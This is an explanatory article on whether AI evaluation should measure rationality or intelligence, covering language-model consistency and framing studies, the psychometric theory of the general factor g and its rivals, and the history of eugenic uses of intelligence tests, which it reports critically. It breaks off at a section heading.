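# Rationality and intelligence as targets for AI evaluation

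## What it means to measure intelligence or rationality

AI evaluation tests what an AI system can do and how dependably it can do it. Most evaluations use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. Many systems take the same benchmark so that developers, buyers and regulators can compare them. People often read high scores as a sign of general intelligence, a concept whose statistical form comes from a century of mental testing on humans. Some researchers think evaluations should instead measure rationality, meaning how well a system's beliefs fit its evidence and how well its choices serve its goals. Some authors treat intelligence and rationality as near synonyms, while others treat them as separate traits, so that a person or machine can be strong in one and weak in the other.

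### A high score and an inconsistent answer

DeepSeek V4-Pro, a large language model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, does well on hard exams. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company's technical report, lists scores of 89.1% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 94.0% on the February 2026 problems of HMMT, a mathematics contest. Both figures are DeepSeek's own, with the model's reasoning effort set to "high". In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) gave a later release of the model, also at high effort, a small table about 300 batteries. The batteries came from either an older or a newer production line, and technicians had charged them either slowly or fast. The table showed how many in each group kept most of their capacity.

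The question was this. Pick one of the 300 batteries at random and charge it slowly, whichever line it came from. How likely is it to keep its capacity? Potash put this question and its component questions to the model separately, so that no answer could influence another. The model correctly gave a 0.54 chance that the battery came from the older line and 0.46 that it came from the newer one. It also gave the right success rates for slow charging within each line: 110 out of 139 for the older (about 0.791) and 22 out of 57 for the newer (about 0.386). Those four answers leave only one possible answer to the main question:

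0.54 × 0.791 + 0.46 × 0.386 ≈ 0.605

The model's direct answer was 0.6735, or 132 out of 196, which is the success rate among the batteries that technicians had charged slowly. It is too high because most of those batteries came from the older line, where slow charging worked better. The model's direct answer and its component answers cannot all be true, because they break the law of total probability. Under that law, the chance of an event equals the average of its chances across the possible situations, weighted by how likely each situation is.

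This was a single error, and DeepSeek's other answers to causal questions of this type agreed with one another almost exactly. Potash found a more persistent inconsistency when the model had to infer something the text did not state, such as whether a news source was careful or careless. On these questions, DeepSeek's direct and assembled answers matched for most items but differed for a few, under every wording Potash tried. For two other models in the study, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, the gap averaged about two percentage points, so this kind of inconsistency is not inherent to language models.

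In the battery case, an examiner with an answer key would mark four of the five answers right and award 80%. A consistency check would record a failure, and it would need no key because it compares the model's answers only with each other. In every model that Potash tested, items whose answers disagreed more with each other also tended to have larger errors against the truth, partly because two answers that lie far apart cannot both be close to the right one. Neither score shows what went wrong, though. The model may have a poor grasp of cause and effect, may have read the question carelessly, or may be generally weak at holding consistent beliefs, and these possibilities call for different tests.

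### Constructs, batteries and validity

In psychology, a construct is a trait that nobody can observe directly and that researchers infer from test scores. Intelligence, rationality and spatial reasoning are all constructs. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023) argue in *Evaluating General-Purpose AI with Psychometrics* that AI evaluation should move from testing tasks to testing constructs, because nobody can list in advance everything that users will ask of a general-purpose system. It makes sense, they write, to test a program on driving if it is meant to drive a car. A measure of spatial reasoning is more useful for predicting whether a system can find its way in a new place, recognise a rotated shape and draw up the plans for an engine.

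A single test is weak evidence of a trait, so psychologists usually give a battery, which is a set of different tests taken by the same people (or, in AI, the same models). They then look at the correlations among the scores, because tests that measure the same trait should correlate. A correlation is a number between −1 and +1. It is close to +1 when those who do well on one test also do well on the other, close to 0 when one score doesn't help predict the other, and negative when high scores on one go with low scores on the other.

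It is risky to call a model "coherent" on the strength of a single check. For example, *OptimismBench* (2026), a study of bias in language models' forecasts, reports two checks on the same five models. One looked for conjunction errors, where a model rates "A and B" as more probable than A alone. The other looked for reversals, where a model's estimate moves the wrong way as a stated quantity, such as a dose, increases. Claude Opus 4.6 made no conjunction errors but got 29.2% of the dose comparisons backwards. Mistral Large had the highest error rate of the five on conjunctions, at 10%, and the lowest on doses, at 27.8%. The correlation between the two error rates is about −0.75, but five models with such similar scores are far too few to support any conclusion from it.

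A good test needs both reliability and construct validity. A test is reliable if it gives stable results when repeated under the same conditions, and it has construct validity to the degree that it measures the trait it is said to measure. Wang and colleagues point out that a test of numerical reasoning should not depend on language proficiency. Suppose an employer tests job applicants' numerical reasoning with long word problems in English, and half the applicants began learning English last year. They take the test twice, a month apart, and their scores barely change, so the test is reliable. But the weak readers score lowest both times, regardless of their ability with numbers, because the test mostly measures how well they read English. It is therefore not a valid test of numerical reasoning, and repeating it would not reveal this problem. To find it, the employer would have to compare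 the scores with another measure of numerical reasoning, or with how well people later handle figures at work.

A test that is valid for people is also not necessarily valid for machines. Wang and colleagues describe personality questionnaires on which reversing the order of the questions can substantially alter a language model's answers, though it would hardly affect a person's. They also give the example of processing speed, which psychologists treat as an important sign of intelligence in people. Smaller language models typically run faster than larger ones, but nobody takes that as evidence that they are more intelligent. Tests of intelligence or rationality that work on people therefore need new evidence of validity before anyone relies on them for models.

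### Two kinds of rationality

Epistemic rationality means holding beliefs, and degrees of confidence, that fit the evidence. Instrumental rationality means choosing the actions that best serve one's goals, given one's beliefs. The battery answers were an epistemic failure because they lacked coherence, which is the consistency of an agent's beliefs or preferences with one another, whatever their content. Coherence is only part of rationality. Someone who is sure the moon is hollow and reasons flawlessly from there has coherent beliefs that do not fit the evidence.

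Instrumental rationality is harder to test, because an evaluator rarely knows what the agent's goals are. Evaluators usually look instead for choices that no stable set of goals would explain. The best-known example is the framing effect, in which an agent decides differently when the same choice is reworded. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, looked for this effect in 240 invented scenarios about health, money, careers and legal disputes. In one, a user is considering putting $8,000 of $20,000 in savings into a friend's startup. One version of the prompt gives a 60% chance that the investment will lead to a positive financial outcome, and the other gives a 40% chance that it will not.

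OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) reports that GPT-5 scored 94.6% on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, but the model changed its recommendation between the two wordings in 33.4% of cases. It could answer "yes", "no" or "uncertain", and nearly all the changes were into or out of "uncertain". It switched between "yes" and "no" in 1.47% of cases. Chance variation seems unlikely to explain so many changes. When Zhang and colleagues repeated conversational versions of the prompts on three other models, the recommendations differed in about 7% of comparisons with identical wording and about 34% with the opposite framing. They did not run that check on GPT-5.

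Other studies found the opposite for some models. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) asked 20 models to choose between pairs of gambles. Wording the gambles as gains or losses had little effect on reasoning models, which are trained to work through mathematical problems. It affected conversational models considerably, and more than it affected the 360 people who faced the same gambles. *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026) covers only models that answer without a reasoning stage. Most of them showed a smaller framing gap when they could read extra information before choosing, but two kept gaps of 28 to 66 percentage points.

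Part of the disagreement probably comes from the questions. Ge and colleagues gave the payoffs and either stated the odds or showed a run of past results, so an agent that wants the highest expected payoff has a definite best choice. The startup scenario leaves out what the friend's firm might return and how badly the user would take the loss, so "yes", "no" and "uncertain" are all defensible answers. Changing the answer when only the wording has changed is a fault, but moving from "uncertain" to "no" is a much milder one than switching between "yes" and "no".

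### Two meanings of intelligence

Much of the argument over intelligence and rationality arises because psychologists and AI researchers use the word "intelligence" differently. In psychology, intelligence in practice means the set of mental abilities that intelligence tests measure, which psychologists often sum up in a single general factor called g. Keith Stanovich, a psychologist who has long studied how to measure rational thinking, deliberately uses this narrow sense. Common IQ tests contain no framing problems and do not check whether people are overconfident or whether their probabilities add up. Under this definition, rationality is a separate construct, and researchers have to test people to find out how closely it is related to intelligence.

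Many AI researchers define intelligence by success in the world. AI pioneer Nils Nilsson defined it as the quality that enables an entity to "function appropriately and with foresight in its environment". Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's formal definition similarly scores an agent on how well it achieves goals across many environments. Such definitions are close to instrumental rationality. *(Ir)rationality in AI* (Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi, 2023) surveys the field and finds no agreed definition of a rational agent, but it describes the common account of rational behaviour as acting to achieve the best outcome, or the best expected outcome. *Normative and Descriptive Rationality* (2018), which quotes Nilsson's definition, notes that AI researchers often use rationality as a stand-in for intelligence because intelligence is so hard to define.

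The same article objects to the habit, arguing that rationality cannot just be maximising utility (a number for how much an outcome is worth), since anyone who judges conduct by that standard could no longer describe an act as rational but wrong. This objection works only if "utility" means moral worth. In most AI work it means whatever the designer told the system to pursue, and a program can pursue a bad aim very efficiently. The article argues more convincingly that people ordinarily use "rationality" to mean more than pursuing a goal efficiently, including having reasons that one could give to others.

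The advice to measure rationality instead of intelligence means different things to different audiences. To a psychologist, it means that ability tests leave out something important that evaluators should measure. This claim is empirical and could be false. If scores on rationality tests tracked ability scores closely enough, adding those tests would give evaluators little new information.

To an AI researcher who follows Nilsson, the same advice can sound like a proposal to replace one target with an identical one. But it still matters for scoring, because success depends on knowledge and luck as well as good choices, whereas instrumental rationality concerns only the choice, given what the agent believes. For example, one medical advice system might know a great deal of pharmacology but be overconfident, while another knows little, reports low confidence and refers most patients to a doctor.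 The first may well help more people, even though the second may be more rational. Anyone who proposes to rank AI systems by rationality alone has to accept that the second could rank higher, or explain why knowledge should also count.

The case for rationality as the target of AI evaluation draws on several authors. Stanovich and his colleague Richard West argue that rational thinking in people is partly separate from what intelligence tests measure and deserves its own tests. The computer scientist Stuart Russell proposes rationality, in a form that allows for limited computing power, as a formal account of what intelligence in a machine should be. Narun Raman and colleagues propose testing language models against the standards of economic decision theory before anyone relies on them to make decisions. These positions support one another less than they appear to, because Stanovich and West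 treat intelligence and rationality as two traits, while Russell defines intelligence in terms of rationality. An argument that borrows from both must therefore use one meaning of "intelligence" throughout. It also needs evidence that the separation Stanovich and West describe exists in AI models, which studies of people cannot provide.

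## The general factor of intelligence and what might explain it

People who do well on one cognitive test tend to do well on others, even when the tests have little in common. Someone with a large vocabulary, for example, is likely to be better than average at picturing a shape after it is rotated. Psychologists call this pattern of positive correlations among all cognitive tests the positive manifold. *Process Overlap Theory* (Kovacs and Conway, 2016) describes it as perhaps the most replicated result in psychology. Psychologists usually summarize the pattern with a general factor, g, but they disagree about what g represents. It could be a single ability that people use in every test, or a summary of many separate abilities, much as a cost-of-living index summarizes many prices.

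### Spearman's schoolchildren

In *General Intelligence* (1904), the English psychologist Charles Spearman reported experiments on 123 people, most of them schoolchildren. At a preparatory school that mainly trained boys for Harrow, he played pairs of notes on a single-stringed instrument and had the boys write down which was higher. He compared their accuracy with their age-adjusted class rank and with a ranking of their musical ability.

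All 15 correlations among his six measures (classics, French, English, mathematics, pitch discrimination and music) were positive. The highest was 0.83, between classics and French, and the lowest was 0.40, between pitch discrimination and music. Boys who did well in Latin and Greek also tended to be better at telling two notes apart, with a correlation of 0.66.

Spearman knew that measurement errors weaken correlations. If he ranked the boys' hearing inaccurately, their hearing would seem less related to their Latin than it was. He therefore divided each correlation by a figure for how closely separate measurements of the same thing agreed. To check the method, he had a man and a woman shoot at the same sequence of numbered bands on a target. The man's rounds correlated 0.74 with each other, the woman's 0.36, and his hits correlated 0.52 with hers. Dividing 0.52 by the square root of 0.74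 × 0.36 gives about 1, which is correct because both had aimed at the same bands.

Spearman then used this correction to estimate the correlation between what the children's measures of intelligence had in common and what their sensory measures had in common. It was 1.01 in a village school and 1.04 at the preparatory school. No true correlation can exceed 1, so the estimates were rough, and the main pitch results at the preparatory school came from only 22 boys. He averaged the 1.04 with 0.96 from a second method and concluded that the two common elements were the same.

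Spearman inferred that all intellectual activities share a "common fundamental Function (or group of Functions)". He left open whether there was one function or several, and in the 1904 article he deliberately did not say what it might be. He later suggested a kind of mental energy. He also held that each activity draws on something specific to itself, and he put the ratio of common to specific at 99 to 1 for classics, 74 to 26 for mathematics and 49 to 51 for music.

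### A worked example with one factor

Factor analysis, which developed alongside Spearman's theory, accounts for the correlations among many tests with a few unobserved variables, called factors. A test's loading on a factor is the strength of its relation to that factor. If a set of tests share only one factor and nothing else, the correlation between any two of them equals the product of their loadings.

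Suppose four tests have loadings of 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5 on a single factor. The last of them, digit span, asks people to repeat a list of digits from memory. The correlations are then as follows:

| Test (loading) | Arithmetic | Mental rotation | Digit span |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary (0.8) | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Arithmetic (0.7) | | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Mental rotation (0.6) | | | 0.30 |

A researcher who had only the correlations could check whether one factor is enough. Split the four tests into two pairs and multiply the pairs' correlations, then do the same with a different split. The gap between the two products is called a tetrad difference:

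0.56 × 0.30 − 0.48 × 0.35 = 0.168 − 0.168 = 0

The tetrad difference has to be zero here because each product contains the same four loadings (0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.168). If a tetrad difference is clearly not zero, the tests share something beyond a single factor. Positive correlations alone therefore do not show that one factor is enough to explain them.

A test's squared loading is the share of its variance, or spread of scores, that the factor accounts for. The shares for the four tests are 64%, 49%, 36% and 25%, and their average is 43.5%. Many studies instead report a figure from principal component analysis. The first principal component is the weighted sum of the test scores that captures as much of the total variance as possible, which is about 57% in this example.

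The component's share is larger because it includes some of the variance peculiar to each test, such as measurement error, while the factor accounts only for variance the tests share. If four tests did not correlate at all, for example, a common factor would account for none of their variance, but the first component would still capture 25%, since each test makes up a quarter of the total.

This makes published figures on the size of g easy to misread. *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* (Conway, Kovacs and colleagues, 2021) states that g typically accounts for 40–60% of the variance in intelligence tests. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026), which looks for a similar factor among AI models, gives the same range for the first principal component. A difference between a factor from one study and a component from another may come only from the method.

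### From separate abilities to a hierarchy

Real test batteries rarely fit a single factor as well as the worked example does. Vocabulary and reading comprehension correlate more strongly with each other than either does with mental rotation, so a battery that includes all three needs at least one extra factor for the verbal tests. If vocabulary and arithmetic in the example correlated at 0.70 instead of 0.56, the tetrad difference would be 0.042 instead of zero.

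In 1938 the American psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed replacing g with a set of "primary mental abilities" that did not correlate with one another. His model included the clusters of similar tests that Spearman's had wrongly left out, but it failed because it left out the correlations between clusters. People with strong verbal ability also tend to have strong spatial ability, for example, and a factor analysis of the abilities themselves produces a general factor above them.

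Raymond Cattell, later joined by John Horn, divided intelligence differently. Fluid intelligence is the ability to solve new problems without relying on earlier learning, for example working out which shape completes an unfamiliar pattern. Crystallized intelligence is the ability to solve problems with knowledge and skills a person already has, and vocabulary tests measure it well. Cattell and Horn's scheme also had factors for visual ability, speed and retrieval from memory, but no general factor.

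Fluid and crystallized intelligence are worth distinguishing because fluid ability peaks in early adulthood, while crystallized ability keeps improving. The two have also changed at different rates across generations. Kovacs and Conway report gains of up to 15 IQ points per generation on some tests of fluid reasoning, but only 2–3 points over half a century on vocabulary and mental arithmetic.

In 1993 John Carroll published a survey of a very large number of factor analyses and arranged human abilities in three layers: narrow abilities at the bottom, broad ones such as fluid and crystallized intelligence in the middle, and g at the top. Psychologists later merged his scheme with Cattell and Horn's to form the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, which ranks abilities from narrow to broad, usually with g at the top. The psychologist David Lubinski described a wide consensus on such a hierarchy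 in the *Introduction to the Special Section on Cognitive Abilities* (2004).

But a consensus on the hierarchy does not settle what g is. Conway and colleagues regard CHC as an excellent model of how test scores correlate, but not as a theory of what happens in people's minds when they take the tests. A model that leaves out g and lets the broad abilities correlate also fits the scores at least as well. And g is hard to distinguish from fluid reasoning, one of the abilities below it. Kovacs and Conway cite a review of 14 studies in which the two correlated at 0.93 or higher, although most of the studies were too small to show whether they are identical.

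### The same correlations without a general ability

In 1916 the British psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed that tests can correlate as Spearman described even if no general ability exists. He supposed that the mind contains many small, independent elements, which he called bonds, and that each test draws on a random sample of them. Two tests then correlate because their samples overlap.

His model can reproduce the table above exactly. Suppose there are 10,000 elements, all of which vary equally from person to person, and that a test score is the sum of the elements the test uses. Vocabulary draws on 64% of them (6,400) and arithmetic on 49% (4,900). On average, 64% of the elements in the arithmetic test will also be in the vocabulary test, which makes 3,136 shared elements. The expected correlation is the number of shared elements divided by the square root of the product of the two sample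 sizes:

3,136 / √(6,400 × 4,900) = 3,136 / 5,600 = 0.56

This simplifies to the square root of the product of the two shares, √(0.64 × 0.49) = 0.56. If mental rotation draws on 36% of the elements and digit span on 25%, their correlation is √(0.36 × 0.25) = 0.30, and the other four values match the table in the same way. The tetrad differences are zero, and a factor analysis would give loadings of 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5. But all four tests would share only about 280 of the 10,000 elements, and knowing that a person is strong in one element would not help predict their strength in any other.

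Researchers therefore cannot determine from the correlations whether people differ in one general ability or in thousands of unrelated elements. This holds beyond the worked example. Kovacs and Conway quote a 2009 analysis by the statistician David Bartholomew and colleagues, who found "no statistical means of distinguishing between the two". In Bartholomew's version of the model, people with more of these elements, or bonds, have a greater mental capacity, so a person's score on the general factor reflects a real quantity. But that quantity is a total, and two people can have the same total with very different elements.

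Most psychologists nevertheless preferred Spearman's account. In *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence*, van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues list three objections to sampling from Arthur Jensen and Hans Eysenck, two leading defenders of g. First, some very narrow tests load highly on g, although they should draw on few elements. Second, scores for repeating digits forwards and backwards correlate only modestly, although the two tasks seem to overlap heavily. Third, brain damage sometimes impairs one specific ability, whereas random sampling would spread the harm across many tests.

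These are good objections to purely random sampling, but the last one also raises a difficulty for the idea of a general ability. Kovacs and Conway point out that damage to one part of the brain can harm spatial ability and spare verbal ability, while damage elsewhere can do the reverse. If people relied on the same ability for both kinds of test, losing it should harm both. A defender of g can reply that the damage affected only a specific ability lower in the hierarchy. That is reasonable, but it means that specific abilities must explain more of people's performance.

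### Mutualism

In 2006, van der Maas and colleagues proposed another explanation, called mutualism, in which mental abilities correlate because they help one another grow. They compared the mind to a lake. If lakes with cleaner water also had more fish and a greater variety of plants, biologists would not have to assume a single underlying "lake quality", because the water, fish and plants could all affect one another.

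In the model, each person starts with many undeveloped mental processes, such as memory, reasoning and language. Each process grows quickly at first and then levels off at a limit set by biology. The processes also support one another. A child with better short-term memory can learn better strategies, for instance, and better strategies make memory more efficient. The growth of process *i* follows this equation:

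dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σ Mᵢⱼxⱼxᵢ/Kᵢ

Here xᵢ is the current level of process *i*, aᵢ is its speed of growth and Kᵢ is the limit it would reach alone. Mᵢⱼ is how much process *j* helps process *i*, and the sum runs over all the other processes. The first part of the equation describes growth towards the limit, and the second adds the help from other processes.

van der Maas and colleagues simulated 1,000 people with 16 processes each. They drew every limit independently, with an average of 3, so a person with a high limit for memory was no more likely than anyone else to have a high limit for language. When they set all the help to zero, the final levels did not correlate. When they set every link to 0.05, the final levels correlated at about 0.5 and a single factor fitted them well. They got almost the same result by switching off the help and making the limits themselves correlate,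 which is the usual explanation of g.

The algebra shows where the correlations come from. Growth stops when each process has reached its own limit plus the help it gets from the others. With 16 processes and links of 0.05, that level is:

xᵢ = (Kᵢ + 0.2 × the sum of all 16 limits) / 1.05

Every process includes the same sum, so someone whose limits happen to add up to a little more than average will do better at everything. The average process ends at 12, four times the average limit. One person's sum can be high because of an exceptional limit for memory and another's because of an exceptional limit for language, so equal scores on the general factor can have different causes.

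Van der Maas and colleagues found that the model still produced positive correlations throughout when about 5% of the links were negative, meaning that some processes hindered others. When they made the links stronger within four groups of processes (0.08) than between groups (0.02), the simulation produced four group factors with a general factor above them, much like the hierarchy in CHC theory.

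Mutualism fits at least one fact about development that theories of g have had trouble explaining. Test scores in the first three years of life barely predict scores at 18, but the correlation rises steeply when children are tested later in childhood. In the model, this happens because a person's final ability levels depend on the limits to each ability's growth and the links between abilities, not on the starting levels.

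If abilities gradually strengthen one another, as the theory of mutualism holds, the general factor should become stronger as children grow up. The psychologist Gilles Gignac tested this directly in *Dynamic mutualism versus g factor theory* (2013), and the result went against the theory.

The study used the scores of 5,200 people aged 2.5 to 90. The general factor grew slightly stronger until about age ten, but much or all of the rise seemed to come from age groups taking different numbers of subtests. The study treats this as a failure to confirm mutualism, though with important limitations. It also could not detect any strengthening before age 2.5.

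Experiments could distinguish the theories better than correlations can. In the simulated population, raising one person's limit for a single process by 1 point would raise that process by about 1.14 points and each of the other 15 by about 0.19. If a common cause produced all the correlations, improving one specific ability would leave the others unchanged.

### Process overlap

Kovacs and Conway's more recent process overlap theory resembles Thomson's model. Thomson never said what his bonds were, but Kovacs and Conway identify the most widely shared processes as executive ones, which keep a person's attention on a goal and block out distractions.

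They take much of their evidence from memory tests. In a word-span test, people memorise a list of words. In a reading-span test, which is harder, they read sentences aloud and memorise the last word of each, so they have to remember words while doing something else. Verbal and spatial scores correlate more strongly with each other on harder tests of this kind than on simple memory tests. The harder tests also predict intelligence scores better. They mainly add a demand on executive processes, which suggests that these processes connect tests with different content.

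According to the theory, each test question requires processes from several domains, such as spatial and executive ones. A strong process can make up for a weak one only within the same domain, so a person has to meet each domain's demands separately to answer correctly. The chance of a correct answer is therefore the product of the chances of meeting each domain's demands.

Suppose solving a puzzle requires passing both a spatial part and an executive part that tests attention. Ana has a 0.95 chance of passing the executive part and Ben has a 0.50 chance. If both have a 0.60 chance on the spatial part, Ana will solve the puzzle 57% of the time and Ben 30%. If both practise until their spatial chance is 0.90, Ana's success rate rises by 28.5 percentage points, to 85.5%, while Ben's rises by only 15 points, to 45%. Ben's weak attention keeps much of his spatial skill from showing in his score,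 and it would lower his verbal scores in the same way.

This bottleneck would explain why correlations between tests are higher among people with lower overall ability. Weak executive processes limit their scores on many tests at once, while the scores of more able people mostly reflect their separate skills. The bottleneck also fits the finding that people's slowest responses on a reaction-time task predict g better than their fastest ones, since slow responses often come from lapses of attention. According to the theory, similar tests form clusters because they share processes specific to their content (Burgoyne, 2022).

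The theory does not require a general ability, because no single process has to be involved in every test. Kovacs and Conway (2019) compare g to socioeconomic status, which researchers calculate from income, education and occupation. High socioeconomic status does not cause high income, and they argue that g is likewise a result of correlated abilities, not their cause.

The theory is weakest in its account of executive processes. Conway and colleagues admit that the 2016 article treated these processes as a black box, and that researchers still disagree about which ones exist and how to measure them. Common attention tasks are also unreliable measures of differences between people. When Conway and colleagues used three earlier data sets to compare a simulation of their theory with a leading model of executive functions, the two did not match. They attribute most of the discrepancy to problems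 with the earlier studies' methods.

Some supporters of g see little to object to in the theory, and one published response is titled *A g Theorist on Why Kovacs and Conway's Process Overlap Theory Amplifies, Not Opposes, g Theory* (2016). A supporter could say that if executive processes limit performance on most tests, then those processes are g. Kovacs and Conway would answer that there are several such processes and that they are largely separate, since scores on different executive tests often correlate only weakly. The two sides disagree about whether g has one source, but they agree that something shared across many different tests limits performance on them.

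### How strong the evidence for g is

Sampling, mutualism and process overlap are all explanations of the positive manifold, which researchers have found in hundreds of studies, across many populations and kinds of test. The general factor is also very stable from one battery to another. Krakauer cites work by Wendy Johnson and colleagues in which the g factors from independently built batteries correlated above 0.95. If the same people took two of these batteries, they would rank in almost the same order on g both times.

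That is strong evidence that g does not depend on one test-maker's choice of questions. Kovacs and Conway accept the result, provided each battery covers enough broad abilities. But the result does not show that g is a single ability. Under Thomson's model, two large batteries would also agree closely, because both would draw on most of the same pool of elements.

The other main argument for g is that it predicts life outcomes. Conway and colleagues list school achievement, job performance, income, health and length of life. The link with school achievement is especially strong. In a 2007 study of more than 70,000 English children, Ian Deary and colleagues found a correlation of 0.81 between g at age 11 and overall results in national exams at 16.

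Researchers disagree about how strongly intelligence test scores correlate with job performance. A widely cited 1998 review by Frank Schmidt and John Hunter put the correlation at 0.51. In 2022 Paul Sackett and colleagues lowered the estimate to 0.31, and in 2024 Sackett's group arrived at 0.22 using only studies from this century. Squaring these correlations shows that test scores account for about 26%, 10% and 5% of the variance in job performance, respectively.

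Much of the dispute is about a statistical correction. An employer can only measure the performance of people who got the job. If the employer hired people by their test scores, low scorers are missing from the data, and the correlation between scores and performance will be weaker among employees than it would be among all applicants. Earlier reviews raised their estimates to allow for this. Sackett and colleagues argued that those reviews raised the estimates too far, especially for studies of existing employees who had not been hired using the test. In-Sue Oh, Huy Le and Philip Roth replied in 2023 that leaving out the correction in those studies underestimates the correlation.

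Even the lowest of these estimates means that test scores give some information about how well people will work. But scores can predict performance without showing what causes it. Socioeconomic status predicts health well, even though it is only an index of other things. Whether g is an ability or an index may not matter to an employer choosing between applicants, but it should matter to a teacher who wants to raise children's abilities, because the theories differ on whether gains in one ability will spread to others.

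### Is g circular or an artefact?

In 1923 the psychologist Edwin Boring proposed defining intelligence, for scientific purposes, as whatever intelligence tests measure. He meant this seriously, as a way to keep claims about intelligence within what psychologists could measure. But the definition can be criticized as circular, because under it no intelligence test could fail to measure intelligence.

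Akbay, in *Psychometric Intelligence Research*, describes the field's history as "degenerate bootstrapping". Every young science starts with crude instruments and vague ideas, and has to use each to improve the other. The earliest thermometers, for example, responded to air pressure as well as temperature, and people built better ones as they came to understand heat. Akbay argues that intelligence researchers improved their tests without gaining a similar understanding of intelligence.

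Lewis Terman, who adapted the first successful intelligence test for use in America, selected questions so that scores would roughly follow a bell curve. For the 1937 revision, he and Maud Merrill removed questions that seemed unfair to one sex, and they judged the new test partly by its agreement with the old one. They admitted that their method was like "lifting oneself over the fence by one's bootstraps". David Wechsler, who created the main rival test, criticised this kind of validation but used the same criteria himself. School grades are not a fully independent check either, because exams and intelligence tests test similar things. This weakens the correlation between them as evidence for g, however high it is.

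Akbay's argument mainly undermines claims about the distribution of intelligence. The bell curve of test scores is not evidence that intelligence naturally follows a bell curve, because Terman built that shape into the test. The argument is weaker against the positive manifold, because adjusting the difficulty of questions does not by itself make vocabulary correlate with mental rotation. Test scores also correlate with health and lifespan, not only with school exam results.

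The tests of memory and attention provide a better answer still. Kovacs and Conway note that psychologists designed these tests from a theory of memory and never required them to correlate positively. They correlate positively anyway, and they too produce a general factor. The field still lacks a way to measure g without intelligence tests. The condition of the brain's white matter, one of the more promising biological candidates, accounts for only about 10% of the variance in g.

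A separate objection is that g is an artefact of the mathematics. Stephen Jay Gould's *The Mismeasure of Man*, best known for its account of the racist and eugenic uses of the tests, also accuses psychologists of reification, or mistaking a statistical summary for a real thing in the head. Carroll replied that factors are shorthand for patterns in the scores, not hidden entities. This is a fair defence of g as a summary. But Carroll also wrote about underlying abilities as the reason people succeed, as Akbay observes, and a factor that is only shorthand cannot be that reason.

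The statistician Cosma Shalizi put the objection in mathematical form in a 2007 online essay, *g, a Statistical Myth*. Factor analysis always produces a general factor when a set of tests all correlate positively, and Shalizi used simulated tests of Thomson's kind to show that this happens even when the underlying abilities are independent. Kovacs and Conway agree about the mathematics, cite a formal proof, and say that psychologists therefore need to explain the positive manifold and not g itself.

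But mathematics does not require the correlations to be positive, or to be as large as they are. If four tests all correlated at 0.05, they would still have a general factor, but it would account for only 5% of their variance. Researchers usually report 40–60%, which is an empirical finding about people. Shalizi's argument therefore shows that we cannot infer a general ability from a general factor, but it does not show that the factor is meaningless.

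The factor also describes a group of people, not any one mind. Although Jensen defended g, he wrote that researchers could discover a mental process by observing one person but a factor only by observing several. Kovacs and Conway imagine the last survivor of a meteor strike, who would still have mental abilities and limitations but would no longer have g, because nobody would be left to differ from.

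## How intelligence tests were used, and whether that history counts against them

While psychologists were developing intelligence tests and the statistics of g, many of them supported eugenics, the attempt to improve a population by controlling who has children. Some used test scores to argue that certain people should not enter the country, have children or receive an academic education. Several critics of AI research believe this history discredits general intelligence as a goal for machines. Others conclude only that researchers should be open about the values behind their definitions of intelligence.

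### From Galton's laboratory to the army tests

In *Hereditary Genius* (1869), the English scientist Francis Galton argued that people inherit their mental ability and that it determines how successful they become. He coined the word "eugenics" in 1883, and the next year he opened a laboratory in London where visitors paid threepence to have their reaction time, grip strength, sight and hearing tested. According to *The Problem with Intelligence* (Cave, 2020), Galton thought the poor were poor because they were intellectually inferior, and wanted to discourage them from having children. But his measurements were little use for finding able people. In 1901 Clark Wissler reported that similar measurements of students at Columbia University barely correlated with their grades.

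In 1905 the French psychologist Alfred Binet and the physician Théodore Simon published 30 short tasks to help schools find children who needed special teaching. Their 1908 revision sorted the tasks by the age at which most children could do them, so an examiner could say that a ten-year-old performed like a typical eight-year-old. Binet warned that the scale did not measure intelligence the way a ruler measures length. In a 1909 book he attacked the "brutal pessimism" of people who believed a child's intelligence could never increase, and described exercises to improve it.

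Henry Goddard, who ran research at a New Jersey institution for people with intellectual disabilities, brought the test to the United States in 1908 without Binet's caution. He believed that intelligence was inherited and fixed, and he coined the word "moron" for adults with a mental age of eight to twelve. In 1913 his assistants tested about 150 Jewish, Hungarian, Italian and Russian immigrants at Ellis Island and classed roughly 80% of them as "feeble-minded". Goddard found this hard to believe, and he wrote in his 1917 report that the study did not establish the true percentage and that poor surroundings might explain the scores. By 1928 he no longer believed that feeble-mindedness was incurable.

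Lewis Terman's 1916 version, the Stanford-Binet, made IQ a familiar term. Terman divided a child's mental age by their actual age and multiplied by 100, so a ten-year-old who performed like an eight-year-old had an IQ of 80. He predicted that testing would reveal "enormously significant racial differences in general intelligence" (quoted in Cave). He also matched scores to jobs, and in 1919 he placed people with an IQ of 75 or below in the "unskilled labour class" (quoted in Pasquinelli, *AI as a Measure of Human Intelligence*).

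During the First World War, psychologists led by Robert Yerkes tested 1.75 million US Army recruits. The written test assumed a good deal of knowledge about America. For example, recruits had to say whether Crisco was a medicine, a disinfectant, a toothpaste or a food. The team reported an average mental age of about 13 for white recruits, which alarmed many readers because the standard for adults was 16. But Terman had set that standard by testing a far smaller group of Californians, and in 1922 the journalist Walter Lippmann pointed out that the average adult's intelligence cannot be below the adult average.

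Carl Brigham, a psychologist at Princeton, used the army data in *A Study of American Intelligence* (1923) to rank "Nordic" Americans at the top and Black Americans at the bottom. In his own figures, immigrants who had lived in the country longer scored higher, as one would expect if the tests partly measured familiarity with English and American life. Brigham instead concluded that each new wave of immigrants came from worse stock. In 1924 the educator Horace Mann Bond used the same data to show that Black recruits from several northern states had outscored white recruits from several southern ones, which suggested that schooling mattered a great deal.

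### How much the tests influenced policy

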